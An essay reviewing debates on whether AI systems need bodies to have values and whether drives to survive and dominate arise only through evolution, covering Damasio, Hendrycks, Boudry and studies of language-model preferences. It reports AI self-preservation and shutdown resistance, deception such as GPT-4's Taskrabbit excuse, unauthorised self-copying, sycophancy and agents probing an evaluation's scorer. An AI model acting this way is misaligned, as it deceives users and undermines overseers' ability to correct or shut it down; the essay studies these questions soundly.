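Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, replied that if embodiment and culture are crucial to intelligence, developers can build them in. They could give the AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. Or they could simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing power but leave his argument otherwise unchanged. He allowed an extra century for this, though he admitted his estimates were "seat-of-the-pants". Chalmers was intrigued by the suggestion that a lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion. But the only reason he found for it in Heylighen's paper was that values need a rich environment, which is no obstacle for an AI that has one.

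The reply rebuts the claim that no AI could have values, but only by describing an AI that is no longer like a brain in a vat. It leaves open whether an AI still in the vat could tell what matters. A rich environment may be necessary for values without being enough. A camera above a station concourse records reunions, thefts and dropped sandwiches, but doesn't rank them by importance. A system with values needs something that does. A simulated human brain would presumably keep the original person's ranking, while another kind of AI would have to get one from its design or training.

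Language models don't fit Heylighen's picture very well. They have no evolutionary past, but their training text contains a great deal of culture and many second-hand reports of experience. A chatbot asked how to get a fridge upstairs will probably suggest emptying it and measuring the doorway, and is unlikely to mention the colour of the walls. It has learned what is relevant from people who have moved fridges. A defender of Heylighen could call these values borrowed, but they seem to be good enough for this task.

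### Somatic markers

The best-known evidence that bodily feelings help people decide comes from patients with brain damage. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) describes patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Their IQ, language, working memory and logic were normal, but they had trouble planning a working day or choosing suitable friends, and their decisions often lost them money and social standing. They also showed less emotion than expected in situations that normally provoke it.

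Damasio proposed that the two problems had the same cause. When something goes badly, a person has an emotional reaction that involves the body, such as a lurch in the stomach. The ventromedial region stores a link between that kind of situation and that bodily state. When a similar situation comes up, the brain reactivates the state, which marks an option as good or bad. Damasio called this signal a somatic marker, from the Greek word for body. Whether or not the person notices it as a gut feeling, it can quickly rule out some options and leave fewer to think through. Without markers, Damasio wrote, the options become "virtually equalized". The person then has to compare them by logic alone, roughly as Dennett's robots do. This is slow and may leave out the lessons of experience.

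The theory depends less on the body than its name suggests. Damasio thought that the brain can bypass the body and put its own sensory regions into the state they would be in if the body had reacted. He suspected that people use this "as if" loop more often than the loop through the body, although the body loop came first in evolution and in each person's development. So even on his account, a person can make a decision without a bodily reaction at that moment, guided by a signal that similar choices turned out badly before. A machine could store such a signal as a number.

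### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group tested the idea with a card game. Each player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100, and every card from decks C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry a penalty. Ten cards from A or B win $1,000 but carry $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D win $500 and carry $250 in penalties, a net gain of $250. Nobody tells the players beforehand that the game ends after 100 cards.

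*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) compared healthy players of the card game with patients who had prefrontal damage. The researchers measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly, and stopped the game at intervals to ask what the players knew. According to *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005), healthy players had a hunch about the decks from about the 50th card, on average, and most clearly understood them at around the 80th. Before they had the hunch, they were already sweating more in the five seconds before a risky choice, and they seemed to favour the good decks. The patients reacted after wins and losses but never developed this response in advance. They kept choosing the bad decks, some even after working out which decks were bad.

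Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players had known more than they said. They asked 20 students the original, very open questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game". They gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire that asked them to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the one they would choose if they had to stick with a single deck. They also judged each choice by the results that player had seen so far, because the game is misleading at the start. One of the bad decks pays $100 nine times in a row before a $1,250 loss.

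Each time the researchers stopped the game, most of the students given the detailed questionnaire could name one of the decks that had given them the best results. They reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it, and nearly all those who chose well could give figures that justified the choice. So conscious knowledge could explain their success, and perhaps the sweating as well. Maia and McClelland also pointed out that the 1997 evidence that players chose well before having any hunch was not statistically significant. And they cited an experiment that altered the decks so that the good ones had more variable results. Players there sweated more before choosing from the *good* decks, which suggests that the response may reflect uncertainty more than danger.

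Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis was about emotional signals, regardless of what the players knew. They added that Maia and McClelland had not tested patients or measured skin conductance, and that the patients most needed explaining, since some of them knew the right answer and still chose wrongly. Maia and McClelland had suggested that the patients couldn't overcome their first impression of the bad decks, which start well. When Fellows and Farah reordered the cards to remove that early advantage, patients did about as well as healthy players. Bechara and colleagues answered that dropping an old habit takes an emotional "stop" signal. Maia and McClelland (2005) objected that the signal need not go through the body, because the damaged region has direct connections to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions. They also reanalyzed their own data and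 found that by the 50th card at least 80% of their players knew which decks were good in the long run. They didn't claim to have disproved the hypothesis, only that none of the evidence required it, and on the gambling task at least they seem to be right.

Even if Damasio's theory is true of people, machines may not need somatic markers. The patients show that a brain that normally relies on emotion does badly when it loses that help. A machine with a different design might never have relied on it, just as a glider flies without an engine. Some patients could also tell which decks were bad but didn't act on what they knew, which is a different failure from the one Heylighen predicted. The game also can't show where goals come from, because the experimenters told everyone to win as much as possible. Bechara and colleagues also mention tasks in which patients without normal emotional reactions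 make better decisions than healthy people.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan discuss Damasio's view in their argument that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. They reviewed five published definitions of intelligence and concluded that a system would satisfy all of them if it had motivation, could predict what comes next, understood cause and effect, and learned from experience. They argue that none of these requires a body. Language models already predict text very well. An agent can learn about cause and effect in a digital environment, for instance by changing a line of code and seeing what breaks. To learn from experience, it needs a way to tell better results from worse ones, which human ratings of its answers can provide.

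Ma and Narayanan are closer to Heylighen on motivation than one might expect. They argue that a system that only predicts symbols has no basis for ranking one above another, so the ranking has to come from something outside the symbols. For an organism, the demands of survival can provide it. Ma and Narayanan think that a sufficiently hard goal in a sufficiently complex digital world could also provide it. They concede that the first intelligent machines will probably have bodies, because a rich and consistent enough digital world would be hard to build.

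Their argument usefully separates a body from the things a body provides, but their conclusion depends partly on how they define intelligence. They treat the ability to create new goals as a feature of human intelligence in particular, and they would call an "uncaring computer algorithm" that only follows instructions intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. Yet they also describe motivation as the force that "sets goals and measures progress on them". In their example of an agent earning money online, the human partner sets the goal and the agent works out the rest. This supports the view that a system without a body can tell what matters for a goal it has been given, but leaves open whether it could come up with a worthwhile goal.

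### Solving problems and choosing them

Mathematics is a good test of whether a disembodied system can tell what is relevant. Any set of axioms has infinitely many consequences, and nearly all of them are useless for proving a particular theorem. A system that couldn't tell which steps were promising would get stuck like Dennett's robots, and it would do worse on harder problems.

Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on October 6, 2026, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). These results refute the claim that a system without a living body cannot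 solve hard problems, and show that it can find the useful steps among a vast number of useless ones without hunger or fear to guide it.

OpenAI's mathematical results are consistent with the claim that people still choose the problems. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model didn't choose them, and choosing problems takes a kind of judgement that finding a proof doesn't. A theorem can be new and very hard to prove and still interest nobody, and mathematicians spend years learning from one another which questions are worth working on.

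The release also doesn't show that the model couldn't have made such a list. A chatbot waits for a question because its developers run it when a message arrives. They could instead run an agent every morning with a standing instruction to look for an important unsolved problem and work on it. It would probably find one, since mathematicians have written a great deal about which problems they consider important. With several criteria for choosing and a rule for when to give up, it would be much like the systems Simon described in 1967. Heylighen could object that the instruction and the criteria still came from people. That would be true, but the objection is about where the agent's values came from, and the agent might go on choosing its own problems for years under that one instruction.

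## Whether the drives to survive and dominate come only from evolution

An agent that keeps choosing mathematics problems for years has goals in the behavioural sense, but it might do nothing to stop someone from switching it off. The evolutionary version of the argument relies on this possibility. According to this version, machines can have goals and any amount of intelligence, but they would lack the human drives for survival, status and power because these come from natural selection.

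### Intelligence without ambition

In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world. People tend to confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, they wrote, because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social dominance. They compared intelligence to horns or sharp claws, adaptations that don't by themselves make an animal want to dominate. In their view, that desire comes from instincts that evolved because they helped animals survive and breed. AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", they argued, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

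Zador and LeCun took their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. The males often fight for dominance, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the males sometimes fight over females, who don't seek dominance themselves. Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

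Elephants are good evidence that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, since the two sexes presumably differ little in intelligence but a great deal in how often they fight for rank. They are weaker evidence about the drive to survive, because a female with no interest in rank still eats and avoids tigers. Natural selection also shaped females as much as males, so it doesn't always produce a drive to dominate, and whether it does depends on what an animal has to compete for.

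In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argued that the goal has to come from somewhere else. In humans, reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because natural selection is a competitive process. Pinker thought it was a mistake to confuse these drives, which come from a circuit in the brain of one primate species, with the nature of intelligence.

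Zador and LeCun infer that because AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, they have no survival instinct or urge to dominate, and that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command". The first inference already goes too far, because a system might acquire an instinct without evolving it. Pinker concludes only that "no law of complex systems" turns intelligent agents into megalomaniacs, which leaves open that some intelligent machine might be one. His confidence that AI won't take over also depends on claims unrelated to evolution, including that engineers test machines before giving them control and that an AI could do little without human cooperation.

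### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin described natural selection in terms that don't require cells or DNA, so they can cover things that aren't alive. The individuals in a population must vary, some variants must survive and reproduce at higher rates than others, and offspring must tend to inherit whatever made their parents more or less successful.

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks thinks AI systems will meet all of them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) compares AI development to the history of web browsers. Users abandoned Internet Explorer for better browsers such as Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with a browser built on the same technology as Chrome. Similarly, a company can train several versions of a language model, put the best one on thousands of servers and base its next release on it. Competitors copy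 what they can, and the company retires the versions that nobody buys.

A model in this process doesn't produce its own successor, but Hendrycks argues that inheritance only requires later versions to resemble earlier ones. *A niche construction-based approach* goes further, with simulations meant to show that populations can evolve by natural selection even if their members never reproduce.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* applies its idea to the origin of life, before anything could reproduce, but the idea would also fit a line of software products.

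Hendrycks supports his looser notion of inheritance with the Price equation, which describes how the average amount of a trait changes from one generation to the next. One common form is:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an individual has, *w* is its number of successors, Δ*z* is the difference between the individual and its successors, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures selection and the second measures change during copying. Suppose half of all AI assistants flatter their users (*z* = 1), half don't (*z* = 0), and each flatterer has three successors while each of the others has one. The first term is then 0.25, so average flattery rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But if developers also retrain the flatterers' successors to flatter a third less, the second term is −0.25 and the average stays at 0.5. AI developers have a great deal of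 control over the second term, while dog breeders have little, because training a dog doesn't change its puppies' traits.

Writers disagree about which things count as the individuals under selection in machine learning. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) does treat whole models as members of evolving lineages. In that theory, competition favours models that preserve the distinctions their tasks require, such as which language a text is in, but it doesn't favour a will to survive.

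So AI systems do undergo some natural selection, if Lewontin's conditions are all that it requires. But they have no ancestors that had to escape predators or fight for mates.

### Hendrycks on selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development, so the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means behaving in ways that spread one's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not one intends to. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. The lions don't intend to spread their genes, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon lose out.

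Hendrycks expects competition between companies to have a similar effect. One company might tell its AI agents never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agents not to get caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies will be tempted to copy them. As AI systems take over more decisions, including the design of their successors, people will have less control over which traits spread. He adds that AI generations could be so short that a process that takes thousands of years in animals might take hours.

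Self-preservation could spread in the same way. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and the other so involved in daily operations that removing it would be a nuisance. The second is more likely to stay in use. This is plausible, but old payroll software can be hard to replace for the same reason, and it has no drive to survive. Selection would produce something like a drive only if some systems acted in ways that made them harder to remove and developers kept basing new systems on them.

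### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks starts with this minimal definition but draws conclusions that follow only from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds. Breeders kill dogs that attack people, or at least stop them from having puppies, so aggression towards humans is a severe disadvantage.

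Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. AI development is untypical in most of them. Engineers make large changes on purpose, whereas most mutations are small and accidental. Companies copy ideas from one another, so the family tree is badly tangled. They think the most important difference is that people choose which systems to develop and release, so GPT-5 didn't come about through GPT-4 competing with other models.

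Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated animals needn't be safe. The result depends on what the breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently.

Competition may also lead the breeders to produce something that none of them wants. A company that would prefer to be careful might cut corners because its rivals do. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became much safer despite commercial competition. An airline with a bad safety record can lose its customers. The security failures revealed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy.

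They admit that AI has a wider range of uses than a reactor and that engineers understand its workings less well. They compare this to plant breeding before genetics, when a potato variety could turn out to be poisonous. But people notice when a potato makes them ill or a plane crashes, while an AI system that misleads its users may leave them perfectly satisfied.

### Selection for usefulness and approval

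People who want useful AI systems can only choose the ones that *seem* useful. Hendrycks points out that human raters reward a model for saying what they believe to be true, so when the raters are wrong, they reward it for agreeing with them. The likely result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that companies, regulators and consumers have pushed AI systems towards being helpful and obedient, to the point of sycophancy.

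Searching harder for a better system doesn't solve this problem. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compared mathematical models of several kinds of evolution, including one in which agents generate variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. If the test measured the wrong thing, the agents' scores kept improving while their behaviour settled on the wrong target, and testing more variants made this happen faster. Natural selection acting on real outcomes could correct the error, but perhaps slowly.

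Selection for approval favours pleasing people over dominating them, because most people don't enjoy being dominated. This is the strongest point in favour of Boudry and Friederich. But such selection could still produce behaviour that resembles a drive to survive. If the maker of a companion app kept whichever version held users' attention longest, it might end up with one that pleads with them not to log off, even though nobody had asked for that.

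In a 2026 warning about "evolvable AI", the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels raise a similar concern. They argue that even if a company selects for docility, platforms that use its models may select for engagement or for getting past filters. They also ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more THC. Boudry replies that this is like tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive, and that the harm comes from human intentions. He seems right about who is to blame, but the app would still plead with its users.

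Boudry also denies that a language model can deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's markings can deceive in that sense because their success affects how far the moth's genes spread, whereas Boudry holds that fooling people has no effect on whether a deployed model spreads. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to domestication. If customers prefer a model that hides its mistakes, and the company bases its next release on that model, the deception has helped the model's lineage to spread. That would not by itself show that the model has a stake in anything, since a cocker spaniel's ears could also have helped its lineage to spread.

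Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with livestock is too comforting for another reason. Farmers selected for traits like the taste of milk, which don't affect whether a cow can be controlled, while developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which is what lets humans control other species. Boudry answers that programmers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This shows that a system can become more skilled without becoming ambitious. But a chess program has no information about its owners, whereas a general-purpose agent may understand people well enough to find ways around their instructions, so chess computers are weak evidence that more capable agents would stay easy to control.

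Developers also can't see everything they are selecting. In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to test for. Boudry responds that dog breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes. But an AI system, unlike a dog, could work out what its developers are looking for and behave well until it was released.

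Boudry and Friederich say that this possibility threatens to be circular, because a system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish. This is a good reply to anyone who uses deception to explain how selection would *create* selfish systems. But if a system had become selfish for some other reason, deception could help it survive the breeding process.

### When AI systems go feral

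Domesticated animals go feral when humans lose control of their reproduction. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that the same process would be very dangerous in AI. If systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money, those best at resisting removal would tend to leave the most copies. After many generations, the systems might well have something like an animal's drive to survive.

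Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a model that spreads through exact copies can't evolve, because the copies introduce no variation. Hintze found that small language models can in principle replicate with variation and evolve, but that large ones can't yet feasibly do so.

According to the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Müller and his co-authors distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Tierra, a digital world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem scenario. It has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, but only inside a sealed-off environment. The Darwin Gödel Machine, whose coding agents rewrite their own code, is harder to classify.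 Müller and his co-authors think it is closer to an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that humans chose the coding tests that determine which agents have descendants.

They disagree in much the same way about models that anyone can download and modify. Müller and his co-authors say that so many people selecting for different things looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry compares it to crop breeding in the Middle Ages, which thousands of farmers did without a central plan. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds because regulators can't otherwise tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

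Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in the computers they ran on. They think such copying could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they don't attribute the copying itself to evolution. Attempts to stamp out these systems might then favour the ones that were hardest to find, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want AI reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control. Boudry would also ban the release of self-replicating agents. He expects some to escape eventually, but thinks this would lead to a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

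Feral AI systems would also start with whatever traits people had given them. One of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because their ancestors were pets. It would presumably take many generations of blind selection to make an obliging chatbot as wild as a wolf.

Losing control of AI reproduction needn't lead to blind selection. Boudry and Friederich suggest that a highly intelligent system might plan its own successors, choosing their traits as deliberately as a human engineer would. Such successors would be neither domesticated nor the product of a struggle for survival. The earlier system would choose their goals based on the goals it already had.

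### Other possible sources

Boudry makes a stronger claim than the comparison with domestication can support. In his view, a system can get a desire for self-preservation or dominance only if someone programs it in or blind selection produces it over thousands of generations. If he were right, ruling out both origins would show that an AI lacks the desire. But evidence about how animals acquired a drive can't show that there is no other way to acquire it.

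Engineers could program a drive to survive directly, and Man and Damasio have already proposed building machines with self-preservation as an overarching goal. Boudry himself describes how machines could pick up human behaviour without the desires behind it. He says language models produce deceptive text because they learned from people, who deceive one another. He regards this as only apparent deception, but a system that copied human resistance to being switched off could be as hard to switch off as one that wanted to survive.

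A machine might also protect itself only because it has a job to finish. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds this argument weak and speculative, and he may be right, but it doesn't assume anything about natural selection, so Boudry and Friederich treat it as a separate argument outside the scope of their paper.

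## What language models trained on human writing appear to want

A language model has never gone hungry or needed to impress anyone, but it learned to write from people who had. If a base model is given the start of a letter from a tenant who has just received an eviction notice, it will probably continue with a plea for more time or a threat to call a lawyer, though it has no home to lose. It can learn motives for machines in the same way. Many stories feature a computer that resists shutdown, so a model trained on them can write a good speech for the computer.

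Quanta Magazine discusses a famous case in which a model may have copied a motive. During a test, OpenAI's GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site Taskrabbit for help with a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Some people retold this as the model's own scheme, but the researchers had told it to hire someone on the site and had given it an account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. The magazine points out that the internet is full of accounts of visually impaired people struggling with captchas, so this was a likely reason for Mary Brown to need help. It was also a good excuse. People mostly make excuses that might work, so a model that copies them will often write something that serves a purpose, whether or not the model has that purpose.

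Later training can strengthen or weaken these copied tendencies. In 2023 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals, and that more training on human ratings increased models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown (recounted in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, 2026). Developers can also deliberately instil a preference for continuing to operate. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on answers that treat their continued operation as valuable. One answer to "Are you alive?" denies being alive biologically, then explains that shutdown would lose unfinished work and accumulated context. Although the training consisted only of single answers, the models went on to argue for their own continuation in longer conversations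 about shutdown and replacement.

Training can also weaken a model's apparent wants. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained its model Claude on examples of safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI systems. In a test where the model faced shutdown, this cut the rate of one kind of misbehaviour from 65% to 19%, and newer Claude models score at or near zero. This suggests that such wants are easier to change than a bodily drive like hunger, which stories would not reduce.

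Such training may change only what a model says about itself. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, suspect that models learn to deny any wish to survive while still acting to preserve themselves. This is one reason researchers now pay more attention to what models choose and do.

### Characters, preferences and ghosts

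In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Training and the conversation so far set the part, usually that of a helpful assistant, and the model writes what such a character would be likely to say. They gave the example of twenty questions, in which a human player chooses an object at the start and sticks to it. A model needn't have chosen one, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that pleads for its life may only be playing someone who wants to live.

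*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the role-play article in warning that an agent with tools can hurt people even if its wish to survive is only part of an act. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell doubts that models have a survival instinct, but she also told Quanta Magazine that a model with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic damage while role-playing.

Other researchers think that training gives models preferences of their own, which show up as consistent choices across many conversations. In practice, this view can be hard to distinguish from the role-play view. If developers train a model to play the same assistant nearly all the time, users will have to deal with that assistant's likes and dislikes whichever view is right. The difference should show when the model plays another character, because the preferences should remain if they belong to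 the model but disappear if they belong to the assistant character.

On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, as saying that developers are building "ghosts or spirits", not animals, because they train models to imitate people instead of running evolution. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists the pressures that shaped each. Animals had to keep their bodies going in a dangerous world and compete for mates and rank, which left them with fear, anger and a drive for power. Language models had to imitate every kind of human text, which makes them shape-shifters. Training on tasks with rewards then gives them an urge to guess the task and collect the reward. Companies also compare versions to see which attracts more daily users, and this favours flattery.

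Karpathy's account predicts that models will pursue things no animal cares about, such as a high test score. An attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, during an evaluation in July 2026, fits this prediction. The agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, according to METR's outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

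Karpathy overstates his argument when he writes that a model "deeply craves an upvote from the average user". A pressure in training can explain why a model flatters people, but it doesn't show that the model craves anything. His contrast between "ghost" and "animal" is also less sharp than those words suggest. He says models remain rooted in animal intelligence because they are trained on what humans have made, and human writing is full of fear, anger and rank. He also thinks developers could and should make models more animal-like over time.

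### What models choose to do

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) looked for preferences by making 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. Most earlier studies had only asked models which of two described outcomes they would prefer.

In the first experiment, each model chose between a task and a version exactly twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically or writing numbers as Roman numerals. Others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors, or inventing silly meanings for acronyms. Models usually picked the short version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference tended to be larger in more capable models. A preference for writing less would not explain this by itself, because it would lead a model to pick the short version equally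 often for tedious and creative tasks with the same expected output length.

The second experiment let models choose which of two questions to answer. Most were real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories that included troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgement. The researchers added a tenth category, "leisure". To create it, they let models write whatever they liked and then had a model work backwards to questions that would draw out similar texts. They turned the choices into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If *R*(A) and *R*(B) are the scores of two questions, the chance that the model picks A is:

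*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*(B) − *R*(A))/400))

A model's favourite and least favourite categories were typically 600 points apart, which means that it picks the favourite 97% of the time. Nearly every model ranked leisure questions highest, and all 20 tended to avoid product recommendations and ethical judgements. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker probably wouldn't welcome. That feature alone lowered a question's score by 310 points, so it lost to an otherwise similar question about six times out of seven. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model spares people's feelings by not answering at all.

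In the third experiment, models chose between professional tasks and then began their choice. They favoured professional, scientific and technical services, and put real estate last.

The researchers also gave the models free time. The 20 models wrote 400 essays on topics of their choice, and a model that sorted the essays by tone labelled 336 of them "contemplative". Memory and attention were the most common topics, and silence and stillness were also popular. The models had less in common when they could use a web browser and a computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

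The models' aversion to tedious work and awkward truths looks very human. Wang and colleagues doubt that it comes from assistant training, since companies want assistants that will do tedious work. They also think it counts against the idea that a model is just playing the part of an assistant, because a helpful assistant would presumably sort the longer list. But human assistants get bored, and people write about boring work often enough for a model to learn that characters tend to avoid it. Wang and colleagues had no access to base models, so they couldn't test how much of the aversion was present before assistant training. The models' dislike of real estate is harder to explain in any of these ways.

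The preference for leisure may be the least surprising result. The leisure questions were meant to elicit the texts that models write most readily, so a model that picks them may like them or may just be producing its most probable output.

It is also unclear what a model gives up by doing the longer task. A person who sorts 160 words instead of 80 loses time and gets bored, whereas a model uses more computing time, which somebody else pays for. Wang and colleagues use "preference" only to mean a stable tendency to choose, and take no position on whether models experience anything. Their evidence for preferences in that sense is good, but it gives little reason to think that it matters to a model which list it sorts.

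### Whether the preferences are stable

Wang and colleagues set out to check *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025). *Utility Engineering* asked models to choose between described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or seeing global poverty fall by 10%, and found that more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Coherence here means avoiding cycles. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has a cycle, so no ranking of the three drinks can describe their choices.

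Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when models had to answer the questions they chose. Cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. But several models strongly tended to pick whichever option appeared in a particular position. When the researchers excluded these models, the trend weakened for questions, and no clear trend remained for professional tasks. They prefer the figures that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring incoherence, but it is weaker evidence that more capable models have more definite preferences, because part of the improvement may come from the order of the options affecting them less.

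Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report that models responded coherently to the economic content of a decision, but their choices also changed with economically irrelevant features. Estimated risk aversion varied nearly fourfold between model families. They could also train a model to have a particular level of risk aversion, which carried over to choices it had not seen in training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that such results depend too much on the prompt, model, version and subject to show that a model has a stable utility function, meaning a fixed scale for ranking outcomes.

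Models' stated preferences are an even poorer guide. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models decisions with uncertain outcomes and inferred from their choices how they traded one kind of error against another. These inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Economists have long known the same about people. A chatbot's moving description of its hopes may therefore have very little to do with how it will act.

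### Whether the preferences motivate anything

People who want something usually make some effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of models. They began by repeating Mazeika's method with seven models. Each model chose between outcomes such as saving lives in one country or another, protecting different animal species, or adopting different policies, and the researchers fitted a ranking to its choices. On average, the rankings predicted 94% of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting.

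Next, each model wrote entries for an imaginary competition: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. This outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was tied to each entry.

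Entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, however. A plain appeal about the importance of doing well produced a win rate of 76.8%, and calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" produced a rate of 61.2%. Entries got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no sponsor, so the models weren't simply ignoring the prize.

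The models had consistent rankings, but these did nothing to improve their work, while a word of encouragement did. This counts against treating the rankings as goals that the models pursue wherever they can, though the rankings could still do harm. Zhou and Ackerman mention an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A model that values lives in one country above lives in another could bias a decision about aid without working harder to help anyone.

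The success of "world-class" also favours the role-play view a little. Praise doesn't usually improve a human translator's Chinese, so the phrase makes more sense as an instruction about what sort of translator the model should imitate.

### Reading apparent self-preservation

In tests, models have sometimes acted against their own shutdown or replacement. Researchers disagree about whether the models had a drive to continue existing, were following an instruction, or were playing a part.

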